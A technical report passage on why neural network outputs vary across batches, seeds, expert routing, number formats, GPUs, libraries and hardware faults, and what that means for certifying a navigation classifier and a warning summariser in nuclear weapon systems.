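Programmers can usually avoid atomic additions with little loss of speed. Thinking Machines notes that a batch often has enough rows for each core to compute whole sums on its own. Where cores have to share a sum, they can combine their results in a fixed pattern. NVIDIA describes such a pattern in its standard library for reductions. Each thread adds up its own numbers, small groups of threads combine their totals, larger groups combine those, and a second kernel adds up what is left. This pattern doesn't depend on how quickly each thread works. The library also has a version that uses atomic additions. It is faster, particularly for short lists, but programmers have to select it.

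Atomic additions are therefore rare in inference, but Cankaya found them in software for compressed models, contrary to Gond and colleagues' statement that language models' kernels do not use them. To save memory, developers often store weights as 4-bit or 8-bit integers, and the kernel converts them back to floating-point numbers as it works. Qwen 3 8B gave identical bits on every run with the server's usual kernel for its compressed weights. With that kernel switched off, the server used an older one containing atomic additions, and the bits differed between runs. The weights file was the same in both cases, so comparing weights files would not have revealed the problem. Reviewers with the kernel's source code could search it for atomic instructions.

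Timing can also affect results when software chooses kernels automatically, as PyTorch can, even if every kernel is repeatable. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that Schlögl and colleagues identified this automatic choice as the root cause of variation in the networks they studied.

### Random draws and seeds

Language models also vary because their developers want them to. The program turns the logits *z* into probabilities using the formula

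*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T* is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading tokens, and a high one spreads it out. To choose a token, the program can lay the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draw a random number in that range, and take the token whose segment contains it. Greedy decoding omits the draw.

The random numbers come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence of draws, so a developer who fixes the seed can repeat the random part exactly. The probabilities can still change. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model answered the same question under two configurations, both using greedy decoding in BF16. Where the answers diverged, one configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know"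 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks the most probable word, so the first configuration continued with "know" and the second with "have".

Suppose the program had used random draws with a fixed seed, and "know" had come first on the line both times. A draw of 0.48 would have fallen inside the segment for "know" in the first configuration and just past its end in the second, where the program would have chosen "have". About 3% of possible draws would have given different words in the two configurations, so a split at this token would have been much less likely than with greedy decoding. But random draws carry a small chance of a split at every token, while greedy decoding can split only where two tokens are nearly tied.

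Using the same seed might not reproduce the same random draws. If all the requests in a batch share one sequence of random numbers, the number that a request receives may depend on how many other requests are in the batch. Bao and colleagues' checking tool looks for this fault, among others. *CoRun* (2026) also notes that outputs can differ when users fix both the seed and the sampling settings, and names changing batches as a major reason.

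PyTorch has a setting that makes it use deterministic algorithms, but Yuan and colleagues warn that results can vary even with this switched on. This is probably because the setting is meant to stop variation between identical runs, not runs with different batches.

### Models that route tokens to experts

Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design. Some of their layers contain several smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. The open model Mixtral has eight experts in each such layer and uses two per token. This saves computation but makes a model more sensitive to rounding. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert, which has different weights. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes the resulting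 jump in outputs, and *MoE Pretraining* (2026) reports that nearly tied experts also switched order during training.

In Cankaya's tests, the router added no randomness of its own. Repeated runs of several mixture-of-experts models on very long texts produced identical bits, except for one model with compressed weights.

In some designs, however, the output can depend on the rest of the batch even if the arithmetic is exact. To spread the work evenly, a developer may limit how many tokens each expert processes. Suppose that a batch contains two requests of two tokens each, that all four tokens score highest for the same expert, and that the expert can process only two. The first request's tokens fill both places, so the second request's tokens skip the expert or go to another one. A request's output can therefore depend on the content of other people's requests as well as their number. *Buffer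 Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) shows that this effect can change a model's answer.

Expert-choice routing, in which each expert selects the tokens that score highest for it, creates a similar dependence because tokens in a batch compete for places with each expert. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) instead sends each token to the experts that score highest for it and drops none. Hayes and colleagues note that Mixtral's standard version also sets no limit on how many tokens an expert can take. The model in Thinking Machines' server test is also a mixture of experts, but batch-invariant kernels alone made all its answers identical, so its routing evidently caused no further variation in that test. Anyone assessing the warning summariser would have to check which routing design it used, because batch-invariant kernels cannot remove a dependence that is part of the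 model's definition.

### What is left for a small classifier

Most of these causes disappear for a network like the navigation classifier if it handles one reading at a time and its developers write it as plain loops for a fixed processor.

| Cause of variation | Navigation classifier | Warning summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Changing batch size | Absent, since the batch is always one | Present whenever the number of users changes |
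| Saved text from earlier requests | Absent, since it reads no text | Possible if the server saves text |
| Atomic additions | Absent, since one core does each sum alone | Possible, mainly with compressed weights |
| Choosing kernels by timing them | Absent, since there is only one version of each loop | Possible unless developers switch it off |
| Random draws | Absent, since it takes the higher of two logits | Present unless it uses greedy decoding |
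| Routing to experts | Absent, since it has no experts | Possible, depending on the model's design |

The classifier's rounding errors are no smaller than those of other similar networks, but they are the same every time it runs on the same input.

Developers could lose this advantage by using a ready-made mathematics library. Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility* warns that the company's library, which runs on ordinary processors, may give slightly different results from run to run with the same inputs. The library has modes that guarantee bit-identical results, but Yang and colleagues report that the guarantee holds only while the program, the type of processor instructions and the number of threads stay the same.

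In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) tested a case close to the classifier. They ran a 12-layer image classifier on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, using one image at a time and a single thread. The software came with two sets of kernels. In an earlier attempt with larger networks, it had used a different set from the one requested without any warning, so the researchers checked which set was running. In FP32, switching sets changed the output bits for all 1,000 test images but did not change any of the predicted labels.

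## How often do these differences change a decision?

A rounding difference changes a network's decision only if it puts a different answer on top. Suppose a network scores answer A above answer B, and a second computation adds the same numbers in another order, which shifts both logits slightly. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for B to overtake A:

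(change in B's logit) − (change in A's logit) > (A's logit) − (B's logit)

The right-hand side is the gap, or margin, in the first computation. Rounding differences between the two computations therefore cannot change the choice between two answers if the gap is larger than the most they can shrink it. If no logit can change by more than 0.01, the gap shrinks most when A falls by 0.01 and B rises by 0.01, so any gap above 0.02 is safe. The navigation classifier's logits of 2.71 and 2.70 are only 0.01 apart, so its choice could change.

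Anyone can read the gap off a single run. It is harder to establish how far two computations can differ.

### The worst case for one sum

Jeannerod and Rump (2013), in *Improved error bounds for inner products in floating-point arithmetic*, proved a limit that holds for any order of addition:

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ *n* × *u* × (|*w*₁*x*₁| + |*w*₂*x*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ*x*ₙ|)

Here *n* is the number of products and *u* is the largest relative error a single rounding can cause. The value of *u* is 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) in FP32 and 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004) in BF16. The theorem assumes the computer rounds to the nearest available value and no number is too large or too small for the format.

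For a sum of 4,096 products in FP32, *n* × *u* is 4,096/2²⁴, or 1/4,096. If the products' absolute values total 50, the computed sum is within 50/4,096, or about 0.012, of the exact sum. Two orders of addition could err in opposite directions, so their results differ by at most about 0.024. If both logits are sums like this one, computed from identical inputs, the gap between them can change by at most twice that, about 0.049.

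If the computer kept its running total in BF16, *n* × *u* would be 16 and the error limit would be 800. The exact sum must lie between −50 and 50, so a limit of 800 is useless. This is one reason GPU kernels normally add in FP32. Rounding the finished totals to BF16 can still widen the difference. Logits between 4 and 8 could each move by one BF16 step, 0.03125, so the gap between two of them could change by 0.0625.

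Actual errors are usually much smaller than the limit, because reaching it would require thousands of roundings to all err by the maximum amount in the same direction. Higham and Mary (2018), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, showed that if rounding errors are independent and average zero, the error grows roughly with the square root of *n* instead of with *n*. For the FP32 example, their theorem gives a limit of about 0.0011, a tenth of the worst case, which holds with a probability above 99.98%. They acknowledge that real rounding errors do not strictly meet these assumptions, since a later error can depend on an earlier one. A certifier could use this smaller limit to judge what error is likely, but would need the worst-case limit for a proof.

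### From one sum to a whole network

Both limits assume that the sum has identical inputs each time. In later layers the inputs may differ, because earlier layers may have rounded differently. For a small network, an engineer can calculate the worst-case error layer by layer. An error of *e* in every input can change a sum by up to *e* times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, plus its own rounding error. Replacing negative values with zero does not increase the error.

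Suppose the navigation classifier has three layers with 32 inputs each, and that in every sum the weights total 10 in absolute value and the products total at most 20. In FP32, the worst-case error is about 0.00004 after the first layer, 0.0004 after the second and 0.004 in the logits. The gap between the top two logits could therefore differ between two computations by at most about 0.017, so every reading with a wider gap would get the same verdict whatever the order of addition.

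This method does not work for large language models, so the evidence has to come from measurement. If the error limit grew tenfold at every layer, it would be 10³⁶ times as large after 36 layers. Real errors also behave irregularly. According to *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026), small errors in the early layers of language models either grow rapidly or disappear completely, and the threshold below which they disappear depends on the input.

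### How close the scores have to be

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small language model over fixed passages of text, first with each passage alone and then in batches of 32, and recorded which token it ranked first at 32,640 points. Because the text was fixed, one changed choice could not affect the next. In FP16, a 16-bit format that keeps three more binary digits than BF16, 62 choices changed, or about one in 500. All 62 were among the 4.3% of choices with a gap below 0.05, and fewer than one in 20 of that group changed. Running each passage alone a second time changed no choices, so batching caused the changes.

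In a separate comparison of formats, 320 choices changed in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The typical change in the gap was eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16, which is the ratio expected because BF16 has three fewer binary digits of precision.

A tester could easily miss the effect. With 512-token passages, batching altered none of the gaps at any batch size the researchers tried, so a certifier who tested only that length would wrongly conclude that the system was batch-invariant. With 384-token passages, batches of 32 altered none of the gaps, but batches of 8 and 16 altered more than half. The software library seems to have used the same order of addition for some matrix shapes by chance.

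In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities instead of choices. They gave general-knowledge questions to four models with 8 to 12 billion weights, using BF16 and a single chip, and ran each test 50 times with other questions in the batch. A token's probability varied most in the middle of the range, from about 0.1 or 0.2 to 0.8 or 0.9, and hardly varied near 0 or 1. The amount of variation was almost the same on three Nvidia GPUs (the A100, A6000 and H200) and Huawei's Ascend 910. It was also similar in four models of one family, the largest of which had over 40 times as many weights as the smallest.

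The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the probability, so the pattern comes from the formula that converts logits into probabilities. If there are two possible tokens with equal logits, each has a probability of 50%, and raising one logit by 0.1 raises that token's probability to 52.5%. If the token already has a probability of 99%, the same change adds less than 0.1 of a percentage point.

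Under greedy decoding, a mid-range choice can still be stable. Two tokens at 80% and 20% have logits about 1.4 apart. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's BF16 comparison, 99.9% of the changes to the gap were no larger than 0.375, so the top token would be very unlikely to change. Variation across the whole middle range matters only when tokens are sampled at random.

The effect of batch size is less clear. Three teams measured slightly different things and got different results. Fu and colleagues changed the other questions in the batch and found more variation in larger batches. Yuan and colleagues changed the number and type of GPUs and found more variation in smaller batches. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared each batch with a passage run alone and found almost no trend. There may be no general rule, in which case developers would have to measure their own system.

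### Accuracy in 12 configurations

Yuan and colleagues made the most thorough measurements of complete answers. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, always using greedy decoding. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They ran each model on every problem in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two types of Nvidia GPU (A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32).

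Results varied most on AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 configurations.

| Model | Accuracy in BF16 (percentage points) | Accuracy in FP16 | Accuracy in FP32 | Answer length in BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
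| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

For the first model, 9.15 points is nearly three problems out of 30. On A100s alone, it solved between 11 and 16 problems in BF16, depending only on the batch size and the number of GPUs. In FP32 it solved 13 every time. The length of its answer to the same problem also varied across 12 configurations, with a standard deviation that averaged about 9,000 tokens over the problems. In FP32 the lengths did not vary.

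Accuracy looks especially unstable on a set of 30 problems because each problem is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points. But the text of its answers was no more stable. For 99.6% of those problems, at least one of the 12 answers differed from the others.

FP32 cut that figure to 5.8%. On the hardest programming problems, though, about 24% of one reasoning model's answers and 30% of the other's still differed in at least one configuration. The zeros in the table therefore apply only to one set of problems, and FP32 does not guarantee them on others.

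Yuan and colleagues also tested random sampling. When they averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the first model's accuracy in BF16 stayed between 54.2% and 55.2% in all six A100 configurations. The model's average accuracy hardly depends on the configuration, even though its answer to a particular question often does. The average matters to someone choosing between models, but an officer who reads one warning summary during a crisis depends on that particular answer.

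There is less evidence about newer models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of Qwen3-8B in which researchers ran one prompt alone and in four different batches. The answer changed in only one of them, a batch of eight, starting at the 58th token. The effect therefore persists in a newer model, but one prompt is not enough to estimate a rate. Most of the models in these tests have no more than about 12 billion weights, far fewer than the one in Thinking Machines' server test, so the rates may not carry over to the largest current systems.

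### Why long answers are more fragile

Once one token changes, a language model is continuing a different text. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time, then again with changing batches, fixing each answer at 512 tokens. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, and some answers matched completely. After the first mismatch, most answers had almost no further stretch of matching tokens. The comparison is strict, because a single extra word would shift all the later words out of position even if they were otherwise the same.

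If each token has a probability *p* of flipping, and flips are independent, the probability that an answer of *N* tokens diverges somewhere is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With an illustrative per-token flip probability *p* of 1 in 10,000, about 1% of 100-token answers, 10% of 1,000-token answers and 63% of 10,000-token answers would diverge. Measured rates can be much higher. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty cite earlier tests of five models in which 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens flipped. At those rates, 59% to 98% of 300-token answers would diverge. A short warning summary is about that long.

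The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that tokens flip independently. Near-ties tend to cluster, because a model can be almost certain of every token in a routine passage and unsure of many in a difficult one. Suppose that tokens in half of all answers had no chance of flipping, and each token in the other half had a 2 in 10,000 chance. The average would still be 1 in 10,000, but only about 43% of 10,000-token answers would diverge.

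The formula nevertheless fits one experiment closely. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had a small model answer 256 school mathematics problems, using an average of 119 tokens each, and counted 197 flips in about 30,000 tokens. The formula predicts that about 54% of the answers would diverge, and 53.8% did. Clustering may have had little effect here because the answers were short and all of one kind.

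The same researchers then trained a version of the model with a penalty for narrow gaps. Only 38.1% of its answers diverged, but its accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining flips happened at similar gaps to before, with a median of 0.125. The training made near-ties rarer but could not reduce the rounding differences.

Reasoning models are sensitive to small numerical differences because their answers are long and because, as Yuan and colleagues found, the two most likely next tokens often have almost equal probabilities. When Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16, reasoning models produced identical answers 10 to 15 percentage points less often than ordinary models of the same size.

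### Different words or a different conclusion

Du and colleagues compared BF16 and FP16 on the same GPU, measuring how often a model wrote identical text in both formats and how often it reached the same conclusion. This is a harsher comparison than a change of batch, because the two formats round every stored value differently. On 100 mathematics problems, a model with 1.1 billion weights wrote identical text for 41 and reached the same final number for 58. On programming problems, a model with three billion weights wrote identical text only 26.2% of the time, but its two programs both passed or both failed the tests on 97.6% of the problems.

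The mathematics figure is weak evidence about competent models, since this one solved only about 2% of such problems in a related test. Ability seems to affect how often results change. The three-billion-weight model solved 27 of 100 mathematics problems in BF16 and 28 in FP16. It solved nine only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so an evaluator comparing the totals would have missed 19 changed results. Another model of about the same size solved 66% of the problems, and only 2% of its results changed between right and wrong. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but less certain answers could be expected to change more often.

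The warning summariser's output is harder to score than a mathematics problem, which has one final number, or a program, which passes or fails its tests. In a summary, one changed token could turn "probable launch" into "possible launch", and evaluators would have to decide beforehand whether those count as the same conclusion. Numbers are a particular worry because Du and colleagues found that digits were eight times over-represented among the tokens that flipped, and a digit in a warning summary might be the number of missiles.

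Every flip in the navigation classifier changes its conclusion, because the classifier makes only one comparison between two logits for each reading and has no wording to vary. A flip on one reading does not change the scores for the next, although it could still do harm if other software acted on it immediately. At ten readings a second, the classifier makes 18,000 comparisons in half an hour of flight. A change of processor or program can flip only the readings whose logits differ by less than the worst-case limit, which is 0.017 in the example above.

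Engineers can count such readings in recorded sensor data and may find none, just as no label changed in the Raspberry Pi test. But recordings from normal flights may contain few readings from damaged or jammed sensors. The classifier exists to handle those readings, and their gaps may be narrow.

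## What happens when the chip, library or compiler changes?

The U.S. Air Force put the Minuteman III missile into service in 1970 and still relies on it. Commercial AI chips become obsolete much sooner. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.1 Update 2*, CUDA 13.0 and later cannot compile programs for three older generations of GPU, the newest of which went on sale in 2017. Developers can still build programs for those chips with an older version of CUDA, but they need a newer chip to move to CUDA 13.0 or later.

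By copying the weights file, a programme office could keep exactly the same weights throughout a weapon's service life while replacing the processor, the libraries and the compiler several times. After each replacement, the amount of work in the required repeat analysis would depend partly on how much the outputs had changed.

### What chip makers promise

Manufacturers promise identical results only within narrow limits. According to *Odds and Ends*, part of NVIDIA's manual for its neural network library cuDNN, most routines in a given version of the library give the same bits on every run on GPUs that share an architecture, or generation of chip design. The exceptions it lists are all training routines that use atomic additions. NVIDIA does not guarantee identical results across architectures for any cuDNN routine.

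NVIDIA's guarantee for cuBLAS, its matrix library, is narrower still. According to a programmer who quotes it in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, it covers only GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of cores, and does not extend across versions of the CUDA toolkit. For matrix functions that programmers build into their own kernels, NVIDIA warns that even changing how a matrix is spaced out in memory may alter the bits.

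Other suppliers limit their guarantees in similar ways. Intel's neural network library has a deterministic mode, partly to support "validation and certification", but it covers only repeated runs on one platform. PyTorch does not guarantee matching bits when a developer switches between its implementations of attention. *Determinism in Deep Learning* (Riach, 2019) lists what must stay the same to guarantee determinism on Nvidia hardware: the number of GPUs, their architecture, the versions of the driver, CUDA, cuDNN and the framework, and how the work is distributed.

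NVIDIA recently added a mode to its standard library for reductions that guarantees bit-identical results on different GPUs. The mode does not cover matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of a network's arithmetic. A programme office that replaced an NVIDIA GPU with its successor would therefore have no guarantee that the network's outputs would stay the same, and would have to test whether they did.

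### An early survey of 75 platforms

In the broadest comparison of chips, *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (2023), Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme ran image classifiers on 75 platforms, 64 with ordinary processors (CPUs) and 11 with GPUs. All used the same version of the TensorFlow framework. With the weights and the input fixed, the platforms produced up to 26 different sets of output probabilities.

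The GPUs were less consistent. Each gave outputs that no other GPU matched, and 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs on the same GPU. TensorFlow timed its algorithms and chose the fastest, as PyTorch can, and which one was fastest depended on what else the machine was doing. In 33 runs on one GPU, it chose six different sequences of algorithms, which gave four different outputs.

The CPU results are a better guide to the navigation classifier, which would run as ordinary compiled code. Each CPU gave the same outputs on every run, but different CPUs often gave different outputs. Depending on the network, the CPUs fell into between three and 16 groups, with identical outputs within each group. The main cause was vector instructions, which let a processor add several numbers at once. A processor with 256-bit vector registers can keep eight FP32 running totals and combine them at the end, while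 one with 512-bit registers can keep 16, so the two group the numbers differently.

The number of cores also mattered. Nine types of processor formed five groups when each had two cores, but only three groups with 16 cores or more. Schlögl and colleagues explain that dividing the work among many cores left each with too little to fill the widest registers, so the newer Intel chips all used the same narrower instructions. A maintainer could therefore change the results by installing a processor of the same design but with more cores.

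Even if the classifier's developers avoid vector instructions and use a single core, a new processor can change the bits of a plain loop's result. Many modern processors have an instruction called fused multiply-add, which multiplies two numbers and adds a third, rounding once instead of twice. In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, this changes the answer to 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. Rounding it to 5.61 before subtracting gives 0.01, while the fused instruction subtracts from the exact product and gives 0.0088. Common C compilers may use the instruction whenever the target processor has it, unless the developer tells them not to, so the same source code could give different logits on the old chip and its replacement.

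These differences rarely changed a label on natural images, but in earlier work members of the team had built artificial images that got different labels on different hardware. Such an attack on the classifier would be harder for an enemy jamming a navigation sensor, who has far less control over the input than a researcher who can set every pixel. Still, a low rate of changed labels on ordinary data is weak evidence about inputs chosen to cause trouble.

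### Changing the GPU or the library under a language model

Schlögl and colleagues held library versions constant, so their survey shows the effect of changing the chip but not of updating the software. Cankaya varied both, using language models and more recent GPUs. To get bit-exact outputs, an engineer had to fix

- the model of GPU;
- the weights, in the exact format in which they were stored;
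- the number of GPUs sharing each matrix multiplication;
- the versions of CUDA, PyTorch and the other software, including the attention kernel;
- the batch size each time the network ran.

Minor variations in firmware did not change the outputs. The outputs also stayed the same whether the network's layers ran on one GPU or were split across two or four, because each layer's sums stay on a single GPU and only finished results pass to the next. Cards of the same model produce the same outputs because they have the same number of working cores and the silicon fixes how their circuits add. This holds even though manufacturers routinely disable defective cores, which differ from card to card.

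To compare chips, Cankaya ran a model with 7 billion weights on seven GPU products, ten times each, with a prompt of 1,134 tokens. No product's results varied between runs. The seven formed four groups:

| Products that gave identical bits | Architecture |
|---|---|
| Two versions of the A100 | Ampere |
| A40 | Ampere |
| L40S | Ada Lovelace |
| Two versions of the H100, and the H200 | Hopper |

Cankaya attributes every difference to a boundary between architectures. That requires a finer definition of architecture than Nvidia's generation names, since the A40 and the A100 both belong to Ampere and still gave different results. A maintainer who replaced one Ampere chip with another could get different bits. In the Hopper group, two versions of the H100 matched even though one has 114 working cores and the other has 132, a difference that the guarantee quoted for cuBLAS would not have covered.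 The test used only one network and one prompt, so it does not guarantee that the two versions will always match.

Software updates had equally uneven effects. Moving from CUDA 12.8 to 12.9 on an A100 changed none of the sampled values, but moving from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the hidden states, the lists of numbers each layer passes to the next, by 1% to 5% of their overall size. Rounding a single number to BF16 changes it by at most about 0.4%, so differences this large must have built up across layers, as Cankaya found.

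Cankaya traces the change to version 12.0 of cuBLAS, whose release notes list new kernels for Hopper chips. The additions also changed how the library chose kernels on the older A100. A maintainer reading those notes could easily have concluded that the new kernels would not affect an A100. The difference between the two updates also makes version numbers a poor guide to how much testing an update needs.

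To measure how much each kind of change matters, Cankaya ran a model on an A100, repeated the run on an H100 with one setting changed, and divided the resulting difference by the difference from changing the chip alone. A ratio of 1 means that the extra change added no detectable difference beyond that caused by the new chip.

| Setting changed along with the chip | Ratio when reading a prompt | Ratio when writing a reply |
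|---|---|---|
| Method used to compress the weights to 4 bits | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Implementation of attention | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Kernel for compressed weights | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Number of GPUs sharing each multiplication | 0.90 | Not measured |

The order agrees with Cankaya's rougher overall ranking, which puts number formats first, followed by attention implementation, GPU model and everything else. The first row is a special case because the two compression methods produce different weights, so a check of the weights file would find the change before anyone ran the network. The attention row is more worrying because all the implementations compute the same formula from the same weights, yet switching between them changed the results several times as much as replacing the chip did.

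The rows near 1 are a problem for anyone investigating a change of processor. Suppose maintainers moved the warning summariser to new GPUs and accidentally changed the batch size at the same time. Reviewers comparing the new outputs with the old ones would see differences of about the expected size, and could not tell from them that anything besides the GPUs had changed.

### Reproducing one chip on another

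A programme office could avoid some of this trouble if a program on an ordinary computer could reproduce the old GPU's results exactly. Cankaya built such an emulator, which needs no GPU once someone has measured the chip. It has to copy each step where the GPU's arithmetic differs from textbook arithmetic.

When an A100's matrix multiplication circuit adds eight products to its running total, it lines up all nine numbers with the largest, cuts off any digits outside a 26-bit window, and adds what remains as whole numbers. Most arithmetic rounds to the nearest value, but this circuit cuts digits off, so the worst-case error limit that Jeannerod and Rump proved does not apply to it as it stands. The emulator aligns and cuts numbers in the same way, with separate settings for each generation of chip.

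The GPU approximates functions such as exponentials with built-in tables, and its results can differ from the correctly rounded answer by up to two units in the last binary place. Cankaya therefore ran these instructions on every possible 32-bit input, about four billion, and stored the results. The emulator also needs a record of which kernel cuBLAS uses for each matrix shape, and it has to reproduce compiler optimizations such as merging a multiplication and an addition into one fused instruction.

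Most of the tests covered single blocks of a model with 4 billion weights. The emulator matched every intermediate value of the simpler kind of block on four types of GPU when they ran kernels whose source code Nvidia publishes. It also matched with the standard cuBLAS library on the A100 and the L40S at every text length tested. On the H100, 37.9% of the values in one step differed for a text of 100 tokens. For that text, cuBLAS had selected a proprietary kernel whose order of addition Cankaya had not worked out. Cankaya checked the complete 36-layer model only on the A100, with texts of 32 and 250 tokens, and found no differences.

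The Air Force accepts emulation that is "demonstrably equivalent". For the arithmetic of one fixed network on one well-studied chip, Cankaya's tool comes closer to that standard than a simulation that merely computes the same formula. But most of the evidence comes from testing samples of inputs. The exponential function has one input, which made it possible to test every case. The circuit that adds eight products takes sixteen 16-bit numbers and a 32-bit running total, or 288 bits, which gives roughly 5 × 10⁸⁶ combinations, too many to test. Reviewers would have to rely on the emulator's description of the circuit, which researchers inferred from experiments, or get the design from Nvidia and compare the two mathematically.

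The tool also reproduces only the GPU's arithmetic. It leaves out timing, how the GPU shares work among its cores and what happens when memory runs short, and nuclear certification depends on some of those. An emulator may be more useful as a record of the old chip. Decades after the last working card was gone, reviewers could still compute what it would have produced for a new test input and compare that with the replacement's output. Someone would have to build and check the emulator while the cards still worked.

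### When the compiler or library is wrong

The differences described so far are mostly between acceptable approximations to the same formula, but new software can also make a network compute something other than that formula. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had found the causes by 12 September and published a technical postmortem on 17 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults, none of which involved a change to the models themselves.

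One of the three bugs was a routing error, which affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another was a wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. This setting caused errors when models chose their next tokens. The third bug was in the compiler for TPUs and affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic's postmortem attributes the compiler fault to a mismatch in precision. The models computed token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler could run some steps in FP32, which the chip handles more naturally. Two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree, and that token could be dropped from the choices. In a simplified example, one step computes the highest score in FP32 as 5.010. The next step keeps only tokens that reach this score, but it uses BF16 scores, in which 5.010 rounds to 5. The most probable token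 therefore fails the test, even though the compiler made part of the calculation more precise.

Anthropic had been using a workaround for this problem. In August 2025, engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second error. The compiler's fast, approximate search for the highest-scoring tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. Whether the error appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after the search, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The effect of debugging tools is especially troublesome for a certifier, because an instrumented copy of the program could behave correctly while the fielded copy did not.

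Anthropic's regular evaluations failed to catch the decline, partly because a model often recovers from an isolated bad token. The company runs Claude on three families of chip and told users that it has "strict equivalence standards" for them. According to InfoQ, it promised to use more sensitive evaluations and run them in more places. The programmer Mike Hearn objected that the published test for the compiler bug only printed outputs, without automatically checking them against a correct answer.

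Hearn's remedy depends on having a correct answer to compare with. Engineers expect small numerical differences across three families of chip, so they have to decide which differences are harmless. A fault that drops the best token is noticeable if someone checks the right batch size, but one that shifts probabilities by a fraction of a percentage point could be mistaken for ordinary rounding.

Libraries have similar faults. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS Patches* lists one, present from CUDA 12.8 to 13.2, that could make some matrix multiplications on Hopper GPUs return incorrect results if the GPU was running other work at the same time. The library could choose the affected kernels automatically, including for BF16. A reviewer who tested one program at a time on an otherwise idle GPU might have seen only correct, repeatable results, however long the tests ran. Such a fault can also make outputs vary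 from run to run without atomic additions or any change in the batch.

Freezing every version on the day of certification is the simplest way to handle changing software, but it preserves such faults along with the certified behaviour. A programme office that had frozen CUDA 12.8 would have kept this one. Correcting it means installing a new library, which may alter other results that were acceptable. This would be less of a problem for the navigation classifier than for the warning summariser, because the classifier is a few loops in C that need no GPU library, and reviewers can read the machine code the compiler produces.

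Nvidia also states in the same release notes that its products are not "designed, authorized, or warranted" to be suitable for military or aircraft equipment, and it does not accept responsibility for such uses.

### Faults in the hardware

Even with the right program, a processor can make a mistake. A particle of radiation may flip a bit in memory or disturb a circuit during a calculation. Chips can also have defects, from manufacture or wear, that cause what engineers call silent data corruption, in which the chip gives a wrong answer without raising an error.

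The damage from one flipped bit depends on which bit it is. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in FP32, flipping its last bit changes it to about 0.50000006, which is no worse than rounding. Flipping the sign bit makes it −0.5. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent makes it about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and any sum that uses the weight will probably be useless. A hash check at startup will not find a flip that happens later.

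Google engineers reported in 2021 that they were finding a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines in their data centres. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, silent data corruption caused six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one for every 400 years of GPU operation. The true rate of corruption may be higher, since unnoticed errors would not have interrupted the training.

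Neither figure applies directly to a weapon. A weapon's processor would probably be a different kind of chip, selected and tested for harsh conditions. It could also be exposed to far more radiation than a server is. Cosmic rays produce a few hundred times as many neutrons at an airliner's cruising altitude as at sea level, and a nuclear weapon may have to work near other nuclear explosions. Error-correcting memory can repair a single flipped bit in stored data, but it does not protect the circuits that do the arithmetic.

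Deterministic software does not prevent these errors. It fixes which operations the processor carries out and in what order, but a hardware fault changes the result of an operation. A passing particle will usually spoil one run but not the next, so repeating the calculation may reveal the error. A permanent defect, however, can be deterministic. If a damaged circuit always multiplies a particular pair of numbers wrongly, repeated runs of the same calculation on that chip will give the same wrong bits and pass a test of run-to-run determinism.

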